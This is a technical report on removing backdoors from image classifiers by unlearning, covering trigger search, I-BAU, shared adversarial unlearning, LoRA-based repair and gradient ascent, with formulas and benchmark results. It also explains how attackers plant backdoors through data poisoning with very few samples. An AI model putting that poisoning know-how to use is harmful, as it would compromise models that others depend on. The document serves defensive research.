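# Removing backdoors by unlearning: dependence on clean reference data and transfer to new distributions

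## Backdoors, clean reference data and the measures of removal

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned association that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not expose the fault. Backdoor unlearning defences train the finished model further, or edit its weights, until it no longer responds to the trigger. Most of these methods need a small set of samples that the defender believes to be clean. The rough argument for trusting the result is that the model is safe to use if it no longer responds to triggers added to the clean samples and still classifies those samples correctly. This argument relies on assumptions about the samples, the trigger and the attacker, any of which can be false.

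### How a backdoor enters a model

An attacker with access to the training images for a road-sign classifier can copy some of the stop signs, paste a small yellow square onto each copy and change its label from "stop" to "speed limit". Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error on all the labelled images, including the mislabelled ones. Only the square reliably distinguishes the altered stop signs from the originals, so the network learns to rely on it. The trained classifier labels an ordinary stop sign correctly but labels one with the square "speed limit".

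Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built this attack on a detector of US traffic signs. Their backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a Post-it note on a physical stop sign, which the network labelled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a variant with random wrong labels, they found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the trigger was present. A defender might be able to remove a backdoor that has its own neurons without much damage to the rest of the network.

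In the road-sign example, the square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and each doctored picture with its false label is a poisoned sample. The poisoning ratio is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trigger as an operation T that turns an input x into a triggered input T(x), which covers both pasted squares and distortions of the whole image.

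Very few poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019) planted a BadNets-style backdoor with about 75 images, or 0.15% of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) needed around 50 samples among about 600,000 face photographs, and their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the data. Tests of defences usually use much heavier poisoning, often 10%.

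Five attacks recur throughout the literature on removal:

- In BadNets the attacker pastes a fixed patch, such as a square in one corner, and changes the label.
- In Blended, which comes from Chen and colleagues, the attacker lays a second picture faintly over the whole image and changes the label.
- In WaNet the trigger is a slight warping of the image, with no added pattern.
- In SIG the attacker adds a faint wave of stripes to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.
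- In Input-aware a second network generates a different trigger for each input.

A backdoor may not have a single trigger pattern to find. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) gave CIFAR-10 images triggers made for other images, and the model still classified 88.16% of the images correctly.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker must control. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences on common code, classifies BadNets, Blended and SIG as attacks that require only tampering with the data. WaNet and Input-aware also require control of the training process. In the benchmark's 2024 results, most defences dealt easily with BadNets, so success against BadNets alone is weak evidence that a defence works well. Blended, which dates from the same year as BadNets, stayed hard to remove on all four datasets.

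### What the defender has

The victim of a backdoor attack usually did not train the model. Gu and colleagues describe a user who outsources the training, checks the returned network on a private validation set and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. The attacker must first pass this check, which is not difficult because the validation set holds only clean images, and these do not trigger the backdoor. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, a backdoor that made the network classify one digit as another raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

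*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting that most work on removal now assumes. The defender holds the finished model and can change its weights, but knows neither the trigger nor the target class. The defender also has no trusted copy of the training set, only a set of clean samples too small to train a new model from scratch. The small size of this set matters because a defender with plenty of trustworthy data could discard the suspect model and train another.

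Papers call this small set auxiliary, clean, holdout or defence data, and this report calls it "reference data". Wei and colleagues allow 5% of the original training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) uses 500 images, and *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses between 100 and 5,000.

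*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences operate after training, and the review describes access to a clean holdout set as standard. "Clean" tends to mean both that no sample is poisoned and that the samples come from the same distribution as the model's clean training data. Zeng and colleagues include the second condition in their formal statement of the problem. Pictures that a defender collects from the web may meet the first condition but not the second, and Wei and colleagues found that the outcome of removal varies considerably with the source of the reference data.

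### Unlearning and its neighbours

In privacy, "unlearning" means that a developer who has been asked to delete certain records tries to make a model behave as if it had never trained on them. The records are known, and the natural comparison is a model retrained without them. Backdoor unlearning aims to remove a behaviour. The defender usually cannot identify the poisoned samples, and the model may keep traces of them as long as the trigger no longer works. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other. For example, removing the influence of 50 poisoned samples may leave the backdoor in place if another 75 taught the same association.

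The two uses become similar when the defender has samples that carry the trigger, whether real or reconstructed. These samples can then serve as the forget set, the samples whose influence the defender wants to remove.

Detection is a separate task from removal. A detector classifies a model, a dataset or a single input as clean or compromised but does not change the model's weights, so after a positive result the defender still has a backdoored model.

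Pruning changes the model by switching off neurons. Wu and Wang's 2021 method does this without needing the trigger. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors close to one, chosen to increase the network's error on clean images. Backdoored networks broke down sooner than clean ones, and most of their errors fell on the target class even though no trigger was present. Wu and Wang therefore removed the neurons most sensitive to these changes. The method needed only 1% of the clean data, which they attribute to the small number of neurons. A ResNet-18, a common image network, has 4,810 neurons and 11 million weights.

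Plain fine-tuning means continuing ordinary training on the reference data with the correct labels. The defender does not use the trigger, and hopes that the backdoor fades as the weights change. In Wu and Wang's comparison using 500 CIFAR-10 images, the Blended attack still worked on 47.17% of triggered images after fine-tuning. Doubling the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, reduced this to 10.20%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.82% before the defence to 88.98%.

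In the 2024 benchmark, Wu, Chen and colleagues suggested a reason for such failures. They fine-tuned two CIFAR-10 models that carried the same backdoor at different poisoning ratios. At a ratio of 5%, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the reference images correctly, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct and hardly changed the model. At 10%, it classified 92% of them correctly, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor far more. Heavy poisoning can therefore make a backdoor easier to remove with defences based on fine-tuning, although Zeng and colleagues chose a ratio of 20% as a severe case for the defender. In 2025, Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning still worked poorly against the Blended attack when the reference images came from the model's own training set.

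Unlike plain fine-tuning, backdoor unlearning uses samples that contain the trigger, or a stand-in for it, and trains the model to stop responding to it. A common method uses the reference data to search for a stand-in, then trains the model to ignore it. Papers do not always separate unlearning from fine-tuning, though. BackdoorBench groups fine-tuning and trigger unlearning together as "tuning-based" defences, while Wei and colleagues use "purification" for both and for pruning.

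### Reading accuracy and attack success together

Experiments on removal mostly use three collections of images. The counts below come from BackdoorBench; the last two columns are simple arithmetic.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training / test images | Size in pixels | Chance of guessing the target class | 5% of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 10% | 2,500 (250 per class) |
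| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 32 × 32 | 2.3% | about 1,960 (46 per class on average) |
| Tiny ImageNet | Objects and animals | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64 × 64 | 0.5% | 5,000 (25 per class) |

The same 5% gives a defender a tenth as many examples per class on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. Most defences in BackdoorBench also scored markedly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the smaller sets. Yet over 73% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

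Two figures summarise a result. Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class:

ACC = correctly classified clean inputs ÷ all clean inputs

ASR = triggered inputs classified as the target class ÷ all triggered inputs

Suppose the target class on CIFAR-10 is "airplane". The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them airplanes. A backdoored model classifies 9,300 of the clean images correctly, so its ACC is 93%. The tester sets aside the 1,000 real airplanes and adds the trigger to the other 9,000 images. The model classifies 8,910 of these as airplanes, so its ASR is 99%. After unlearning, the model classifies 9,100 clean images correctly and 90 of the triggered ones as airplanes, which gives an ACC of 91% and an ASR of 1%. A model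 that is wrong 9% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would classify about 1% of these images as airplanes even without a backdoor, so the remaining 1% is not evidence that the backdoor survived.

An ASR near 10% is harder to interpret. A model that guesses at random among ten classes will pick the target class 10% of the time. A perfectly repaired model can also score 10% if the tester counts images that really belong to the target class, here airplanes, because 1,000 of the 10,000 triggered images are airplanes and the model labels them correctly. Zeng and colleagues treat 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB as the level of random guessing, and count an ASR close to it as a good result. By that standard, their 12.30% for BadNets on CIFAR-10, down from 98.28%, is a success. Wu and Wang report values below 1% for most attacks on the same dataset, which a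 network with over 90% ACC could hardly reach if target-class images were counted. If those images are left out, an ASR of 10% at 91% ACC is about ten times the rate at which the model would ordinarily mislabel other images as the target class, which is good reason to suspect that part of the backdoor has survived. ASRs from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same counting rule.

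BackdoorBench also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. A model that guesses at random scores about 10%, while a repaired model should come close to its ordinary accuracy.

A low ASR can also come from a ruined model. A network that classifies every picture as "frog" has an ASR of zero when the target class is "airplane", but its ACC is only 10%. In 2021, Zeng and colleagues tested Neural Attention Distillation, a form of fine-tuning guided by a second network, on GTSRB. Against one trigger, it cut the ASR from 99.89% to 0.70% and the ACC from 97.87% to 10.06%. They attribute the damage to the method's standard preprocessing, which includes flipping images at random. Flipping is harmless for most photographs but can change the meaning of a traffic sign. Wei and colleagues report a similar case from 2025, in which fine-tuning with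 generated images on Tiny ImageNet reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.04% but left an ACC of 15.39%, whereas ordinary training in BackdoorBench reaches an ACC of 57.81% and 44.94% on the two network types they use.

Some papers fold the two figures into one. The defence effectiveness rate in BackdoorBench is

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in ACC + 1) ÷ 2,

where any rise counts as zero. The repaired airplane model scores (0.98 − 0.02 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.98. The network that always answers "frog" scores (0.99 − 0.83 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.58, which is higher than the 0.50 for doing nothing at all, so the separate figures remain necessary.

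The researchers who made all these ASR measurements planted the triggers themselves. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot add it to the test images, and so cannot compute the ASR. The defender can still measure ACC on the reference data, but needs a substitute trigger to test for the backdoor. A low ASR on the substitute is evidence of removal only to the extent that the model responds to it as it does to the real trigger.

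## Finding a trigger on clean samples and training it away

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they search for a substitute. They add a candidate pattern to the clean samples, measure how the model's outputs change, and adjust the pattern until the model makes errors. After this step, called trigger search or trigger inversion, they train the model to ignore the pattern. The main methods differ in which patterns the search can produce and in how they combine the search with the training.

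### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method of this kind. It describes a backdoor as a shortcut into the target class. A small yellow square is enough to make a backdoored classifier label every traffic sign "speed limit", whereas a clean classifier would require large changes to the images. The smallest change that moves all images into the target class can be no larger than the trigger, and attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so the target class should require an unusually small change.

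To measure how easy each class is to reach, Wang and colleagues write a triggered image as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

where Δ is a pattern of colours the size of the image and m is a mask with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. Where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and values in between blend the two. For each class t, the search then solves

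minimise over m and Δ: ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

on the clean images. Here f is the model, ℓ is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) and |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to class t, and the second favours small patterns. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images ended up in class t.

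The search produces a working pattern for every class, even those the attacker never touched, because a large enough change can push an image into any class. A pattern much smaller than the rest is evidence of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues take the median mask size and measure how far each mask's size is from it. A mask's anomaly index is its distance divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. They flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median size and its index exceeds 2.

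Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 75. The median size is 61 and the median distance from it is 6.5, which becomes 9.6 after scaling. The mask of size 12 is 49 below the median, so its index is 49 ÷ 9.6, or about 5.1. The defender flags that class. No other class has an index above 1.5.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four with a BadNets backdoor and two from the Trojan attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to activate chosen neurons. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 clean classes in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

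To unlearn the backdoor, the defender stamps the pattern reconstructed for the flagged class onto clean samples from the other classes and retrains the model on them with their true labels. In the road-sign example, the training data includes stop signs that carry the reconstructed square and the label "stop". Predicting "speed limit" for these images increases the loss, so training weakens the connection between the square and that prediction.

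This helps against the attacker only if the real trigger and the reconstructed one work through the same connection. Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing the two triggers' sizes and their effects on the 1% of neurons in a late layer that mattered most to the backdoor. The table gives the results, with the last column calculated from Wang and colleagues' activation figures.

| Model | Size of real trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Activation from reconstructed trigger, as a share of activation from real trigger |
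|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, BadNets | 16 | 12.00 | 89% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 16 | 14.71 | 89% |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 25 | 22.79 | 86% |
| PubFig faces, BadNets | 576 | 171.11 | 74% |
| Faces, Trojan square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 47% |
| Faces, Trojan watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 50% |

The BadNets reconstructions appeared in the right place and roughly resembled the real triggers. The Trojan reconstructions appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different from the real triggers and activated the relevant neurons about half as strongly. Yet every reconstructed trigger had an ASR above 97.5%. A high ASR therefore shows that the search has found a pattern that makes the model predict the target class, but after retraining on that pattern, the model may still respond partly to the real trigger.

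Neural Cleanse also assumes that the attacker has targeted only a minority of the classes, since otherwise the small masks would not be outliers. Its formula describes a fixed pattern in a fixed place, which fits BadNets but not WaNet's warping. It is also slow because every class needs its own search. The model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, which Wang and colleagues cut to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early. *UNICORN* (2023), a later framework meant to cover more kinds of trigger, still searches every class and requires a small set of correctly labelled clean samples.

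### One shared pattern for all samples

Zeng and colleagues combined the search and the retraining into one optimisation problem in 2021. Their method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ),

where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i).

Here x_i are the n reference samples, y_i are their correct labels and L is the loss. The inner problem finds the pattern δ that raises the mean loss most without exceeding the size limit C. The outer problem changes the weights to minimize that worst-case loss. Because the search raises the loss on the correct label without aiming for a particular wrong one, the defender does not need to know the target class or try each class in turn. Neural Cleanse roughly corresponds to solving the inner problem once and then the outer one.

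The formula resembles the one used in adversarial training, which protects models against adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to cause errors. Adversarial training uses a separate change δ_i for each sample, while I-BAU uses the same δ for all samples. Even clean networks are usually vulnerable to adversarial examples, but a change designed for one image generally fails on others, whereas a trigger such as a pasted square works on almost any image. Sharing δ therefore excludes changes that work on only a few images and steers the search towards patterns that behave like triggers.

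### The implicit hypergradient

The obvious way to solve the problem is to alternate between searching for δ with the weights fixed and updating the weights with δ fixed. Zeng and colleagues tried this with an existing algorithm for shared patterns on a BadNets model. Over 20 runs, the ASR fell slowly and erratically, and the results varied widely between runs. They give two reasons. The algorithm adds together patterns made for individual images, and these can cancel out. The alternating method also ignores how a change in the weights changes the pattern that the search would find. Ignoring this is harmless if the search has found the true maximum, but a short search on a deep network rarely does.

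Let δ(θ) be the pattern that the search returns when the weights are θ. The defender wants to reduce ψ(θ) = H(δ(θ), θ), which depends on the weights both directly and through the pattern. The chain rule gives

∇ψ(θ) = ∇_θ H + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇_δ H.

The first term is the direct gradient, which treats the pattern as fixed. The second is the indirect gradient, which accounts for how the pattern changes with the weights. The matrix ∇δ(θ), called the response Jacobian, gives the rate at which each coordinate of the pattern changes with each weight. Zeng and colleagues use an approximate Jacobian and call the resulting sum of the two terms the implicit hypergradient.

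The response Jacobian is too expensive to calculate directly, so Zeng and colleagues derive it from two conditions. The first is stationarity: the search has stopped where ∇_δ H = 0, so no small change in the pattern alters the loss to first order. If this remains true as the weights change, differentiating the equation gives

∇²_δδ H · ∇δ(θ) + ∇²_δθ H = 0.

The second condition is that the matrix ∇²_δδ H, which describes the curvature of the loss in the pattern, is invertible. The Jacobian is then

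∇δ(θ) = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H.

One round of I-BAU has four steps:

1. Start with δ = 0 and increase the mean loss by gradient ascent, keeping the norm of δ within C.
2. Approximate the product of the response Jacobian and ∇_δ H with a few iterations of a numerical solver, which avoids computing the inverse. Zeng and colleagues used five iterations.
3. Add the result to the direct gradient.
4. Move the weights a small step against the sum.

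If stationarity holds exactly, ∇_δ H and the whole indirect term are zero, so the correction matters only when the search has stopped early. In that case, the formula for the Jacobian is an approximation. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with second-order optimisation methods, which tolerate inaccurate curvature. The main evidence for the correction is therefore experimental. In their BadNets test, the ASR fell faster and more smoothly than with the alternating method, and a single round was often enough.

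### A linear example

A model with two weights illustrates the search and the training step. The reference data are the points (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. The model has weights w = (1, 5) and predicts the sign of w · x. Its logistic loss on a point is ln(1 + exp(−y · (w · x))), and δ may have a norm of at most 1.

The second coordinate represents the trigger. It is zero in both reference samples, so the model classifies them correctly whatever its second weight is. The mean loss is 0.31. Plain fine-tuning on these samples would never change the second weight, because the loss gradient for that weight is exactly zero.

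Adding δ to both points changes w · x by w · δ. The mean loss is highest when this change is as large as possible, so a worst δ points in the direction of the weights. Dividing (1, 5) by its length, √26 or about 5.10, gives a δ of about (0.20, 0.98). The opposite pattern raises the mean loss equally by pushing the other point to the wrong side. With this δ, the point labelled +1 stays on the correct side with a loss near zero. The point labelled −1 gets a score of −1 + 5.10 = 4.10, which puts it on the wrong side with a loss of 4.12. The mean loss rises from 0.31 to 2.06.

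Ordinary adversarial training would give each point its own pattern and push both points onto the wrong side of the decision boundary, for a mean loss of 4.12. The shared δ can push only one of them across, similar to how a trigger sends inputs towards a single class.

With δ fixed, the gradient of the mean loss with respect to the weights is about (−0.40, 0.48). One gradient descent step with step size 1 changes the weights to about (1.40, 4.52), so the model now relies more on the real feature and less on the trigger coordinate. The highest mean loss that any pattern of norm at most 1 can now cause is 1.69, and the mean loss on the clean points has fallen to 0.22. The weight on the trigger coordinate is still large, so removing the backdoor takes more steps.

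The maximum in this example lies on the boundary, since a longer δ would increase the loss further. The gradient ∇_δ H there is about (0.49, 2.45), so the stationarity condition fails. The invertibility condition also fails, because the loss curves only in the direction of the weights. The direct gradient is still exact, because a small change in the weights moves the worst δ along the circle of norm 1, which to first order does not change the loss.

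Zeng and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that H is strongly convex in δ, and any such function reaches its maximum over a ball on the boundary, as in this example. The theorem is therefore weak support for the method on deep networks, whose loss is also generally not convex in the input.

### I-BAU's results on CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 10,000 images, and trained a small convolutional network on it. The defender received 5,000 clean images from outside the training set, and another 5,000 served as the test set. They set C to 10. The all-to-all attack uses the BadNets trigger but shifts each label to the next, so class 1 becomes class 2.

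| Attack | No defence: ACC / ASR | Neural Cleanse: ACC / ASR | I-BAU: ACC / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94% / 98.28% | 83.42% / 8.76% | 83.35% / 12.30% |
| Blended | 84.82% / 99.78% | 83.08% / 33.96% | 82.30% / 12.96% |
| All-to-all | 86.38% / 85.02% | 85.38% / 82.88% | 80.34% / 10.46% |

Neural Cleanse did slightly better against BadNets, whose small patch suits its search. It left a third of the Blended attack in place, perhaps because it penalizes large masks and the Blended pattern covers the whole image. It hardly affected the all-to-all attack, which targets every class, so no class stands out as an outlier. I-BAU reduced the ASR to between 10% and 13% in all three cases, though the all-to-all repair lowered ACC by six points. I-BAU also took an average of only 6.8 seconds to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

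These figures probably overstate I-BAU's performance somewhat. Zeng and colleagues report its ASR at the point where its ACC had fallen to about the level of the best competing defence. A real defender lacks that comparison and cannot see the ASR, so choosing when to stop is harder. In the all-to-all case, ordinary classification errors may not fully explain the remaining ASR. A model with an ACC of 80.34% and evenly spread errors would assign about 2% of images to the next class, well below the 10.46% measured. The reference and test images also came from the same collection, so the experiment does not test the repair on a different kind of input.

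The defence also depends on the size limit C. Zeng and colleagues varied C on GTSRB against a watermark trigger with a norm of 8.74. The defence was effective when C exceeded that norm, and raising C further had little effect on ACC. They therefore recommend a generous limit, which is sensible when the defender does not know the trigger's size. A larger limit does not help if the trigger changes each image differently, because no single δ can then reproduce it.

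### Using the backdoored model to narrow the search

WaNet and Input-aware triggers change each image differently. Zeng and colleagues present case studies of I-BAU against both, but the method's formula gives no reason to expect it to succeed in general. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) raised this objection and returned to a separate perturbation for each reference sample.

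The clear advantage of separate perturbations is that training against all of them would also limit the backdoor, if the search allows every change that the trigger makes to the reference samples. The ASR on those samples can then be no higher than the share that some allowed perturbation causes the model to misclassify. But this limit is very loose, and in an example on Tiny ImageNet, the ASR and this share differed by 96 percentage points. Most of the training goes into weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, and ACC suffers.

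The method, usually shortened to SAU, narrows the search by keeping a frozen copy of the original backdoored model. Suppose this copy labels a picture of a dog "airplane" when the trigger is added. The trigger still works on the repaired model only if that model also predicts "airplane". If it predicts "dog" or "frog", the attack on that image has failed. Every trigger that still works must therefore make both models predict the same wrong label. Wei, Zhang and colleagues call an input that does this a shared adversarial example, and they train only against such inputs.

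For each reference sample, the search looks for a perturbation that raises the loss of both models and keeps their output probabilities close together. The defender then trains the working model on two terms. One is the ordinary loss on the clean sample. The other is

−ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the working model gives to the frozen model's wrong answer. At p = 0.9 this penalty is 2.30, and at p = 0.1 it is 0.11, so training moves the working model away from the backdoored model's answer.

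Any other answer satisfies the penalty, including another wrong one. If the model labels an image of a dog with the trigger as "frog", the defence has succeeded as measured by ASR but not by robust accuracy. The mathematical guarantee covers only the reference samples, and it holds only if the allowed perturbations include the trigger's effect. Wei, Zhang and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of six other defences against seven attacks, some with triggers that vary by image.

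### Separating the clean features first

Another approach starts with the features a model needs to classify clean samples. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, argue that earlier searches fail because the defender has to guess the form of the trigger. For the Input-aware attack, they show that samples reconstructed by two earlier methods, including *UNICORN*, differ clearly from real triggered samples even in the network's internal features. However, the defender has clean samples, which provide direct evidence about the features needed to classify them.

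BTI-DBF splits the network into early layers S_a, which turn an image into features, and final layers S_b, which turn the features into a label. The method has three stages.

The first stage finds a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, by minimising

L(S_b(S_a(x) · m), y) − L(S_b(S_a(x) · (1 − m)), y)

over the reference samples. The features that the mask keeps should be enough for a correct answer, while the remaining features should give a wrong one. Xu and colleagues treat the remaining features as those that may carry the backdoor.

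In the second stage, the defender trains a generator G, a network that turns a clean image x into a triggered image G(x). Training keeps the clean features of the two images as similar as possible and makes their remaining features as different as possible, within a limit on how much the image may change. The generator can change each image differently, and the defender does not have to search class by class.

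In the third stage, unlearning, the defender trains the model to give both x and G(x) the correct label and adds a loss term that makes their features more similar. Repeating the second and third stages lets the defender use the generator to search for any remaining part of the backdoor.

The method depends heavily on its first stage, but *BAN* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, points out that nothing in that stage's formula limits the size of the mask. Keeping more features lowers the first loss and raises the second, which has fewer features left to work with. Both changes improve the objective, so the mask can end up as all ones, with no features left for the backdoor. The second stage then has no features to change, and a generator that returns the image unchanged solves it perfectly. *BAN* replaces the first stage with its own way of separating features and reports that this corrects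 the problem.

Even a mask that separates the features may not lead to the right trigger. *REFINE* (2025), a paper on a defence that avoids trigger search, applied BTI-DBF to two CIFAR-10 models. The search recovered the BadNets trigger well, but its pattern for the Blended attack differed greatly from the real trigger. The paper used these patterns to clean incoming images rather than to retrain the model, so the experiment does not measure unlearning directly. However, unlearning relies on the same search, and retraining a model on the wrong pattern does not directly train it to ignore the real trigger.

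### Small repairs with a fallback

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) restricts how much of the model the defender changes. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model by freezing a weight matrix W and training a correction ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 512 × 512 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 in the full matrix.

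Arazzi and Nocera first use such corrections to identify the target class. They train a separate correction towards each class and measure its size and its alignment with the existing weights. A backdoored model already contains a shortcut into the target class, so the correction for that class should be small and well aligned. They repeat the test with synthetic images generated from the model. The two tests agreed for 69.7% of the 89 backdoored models and were right in 98.4% of those cases. When the tests disagree, the defender treats several classes as suspects.

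The defender next runs a Neural Cleanse search for the suspected class, repeating it from several random starting points to find the smallest mask. If that mask is compact, the defender stamps the pattern onto reference samples with their correct labels and trains only the low-rank correction. If it is large and diffuse, the search has probably failed, and the defender uses plain fine-tuning on the reference data.

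The reconstruction was compact and removable in about 71% of the settings that Arazzi and Nocera evaluated. In the rest, removal did not depend on finding the trigger. They argue that a trigger spread over the whole image shares many features with clean images, so brief training on clean images disturbs it. Their experiments offer some support. The average ASR of Blended fell to 3.2% on GTSRB and 13.6% on CIFAR-10, but stayed at 48.5% on MNIST. However, they poisoned 20% of the training data in these tests, and heavy poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning.

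Their comparison also gives a more recent view of the older methods. Each defence had clean samples equal to 5% of the training set, and the averages cover four datasets and four types of network. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in only 35.1% of models, compared with 86.7% for the LoRA method. Among models whose target the LoRA method had identified correctly, the removal results were:

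| Method | Mean ASR after repair | Median ASR after repair | Mean ACC after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 8.3% | 5.6% | 54.6% |
| LoRA method | 19.9% | 9.7% | 78.2% |

I-BAU removed more of the backdoor but damaged the model far more. On clean CIFAR-10 models, it and Neural Attention Distillation lowered ACC by 20 to 31 points on average, whereas Zeng and colleagues reported losses of under three points for I-BAU against BadNets and Blended. The networks and settings differed, and researchers may tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Even so, the gap suggests that I-BAU's original accuracy figures do not necessarily hold for other models.

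The LoRA method removes most backdoors well but leaves a few largely intact, so its mean ASR is much higher than its median. When only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data was poisoned, the suspected classes included the true target in just 42% of models. When several classes are suspected, Arazzi and Nocera repair each in turn and keep the repair that makes the ASR drop sharply. A defender who lacks the real trigger can measure that drop only with a reconstructed one.

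### The argument for trusting the repaired model

With all these methods, the defender trusts the repaired model because the patterns found on the reference data no longer work and ACC remains high. The step from there to safety in use depends on six premises:

1. The reference samples are clean. A poisoned sample with a false label would reinforce the association that the defender is trying to remove.
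2. There are enough reference samples. With too few, the search may find a pattern that works only on those images, although Zeng and colleagues report success with as few as 100 samples in one test and derive error bounds that tighten as the number grows.
3. The reference samples match the model's clean training data. Arazzi and Nocera assume this, as Zeng and colleagues do, and BTI-DBF can recognise clean features only if the reference samples use them.
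4. The search covers the real trigger. The allowed patterns must include the trigger or a close substitute, and the optimisation must actually find it.
5. Inputs in use resemble the reference data. The defender trains the model to ignore a pattern on the reference samples, and the same pattern may have a different effect on other images.
6. A low ASR means that the association is gone. A model may stop responding to the trigger yet keep enough of the association for the backdoor to return after a little further training.

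## Unlearning by gradient ascent and by subtracting weight changes

A defender who already has samples that carry the trigger can train the model away from the attacker's answer on those samples, or work out which weight change produces that answer and subtract it, without searching for a worst-case pattern. Other methods reset a few suspect neurons or edit the model's internal features while it runs. All of these methods still use clean samples. Some use them only to preserve accuracy, while others add a reconstructed trigger to them or use them to help locate the neurons behind the backdoor.

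### Gradient ascent on a forget set

Ordinary training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so the loss falls. Gradient ascent moves them the other way. The defender takes a forget set of triggered samples with the attacker's labels, such as stop signs with a yellow square labelled "speed limit", and raises the model's loss on them. This alone would soon ruin the model, so the defender also lowers the loss on clean samples with correct labels. One step is

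θ ← θ − η_r ∇L_clean(θ) + η_f ∇L_forget(θ),

where η_r and η_f are step sizes. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes them as separate controls on how strongly the model retains and forgets. With η_f = 0 the method becomes plain fine-tuning.

The clean samples only preserve accuracy here. All the information about the trigger comes from the forget set, which the defender must get from a detector or a trigger search. Methods differ in how well they tolerate mistakes in that set. Aramandla (2024), in *Evaluating Backdoor Unlearning*, found that Poisoned Sample Sensitivity depended heavily on identifying the poisoned samples correctly. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which uses gradient ascent, could work with a small and inaccurate set.

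Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The cross-entropy loss on a triggered sample is −ln p, where p is the probability of the target class. This loss is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 9.2 at p = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The loss on clean samples cannot fall below zero, so an optimiser can always improve the combined objective by raising the loss on triggered samples, even if this reduces accuracy.

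*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) attributes failures of gradient ascent to a more general cause, statistical dependence between the data to forget and the data to retain. This plausibly applies to backdoors, because a stop sign with a small square shares nearly all its pixels with a clean stop sign, so a weight change that raises the loss on one can easily affect the other.

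### How the trigger shifts to another class

Even after gradient ascent breaks the link between the trigger and the target class, the trigger may cause the model to predict a different wrong class. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this trigger shifting.

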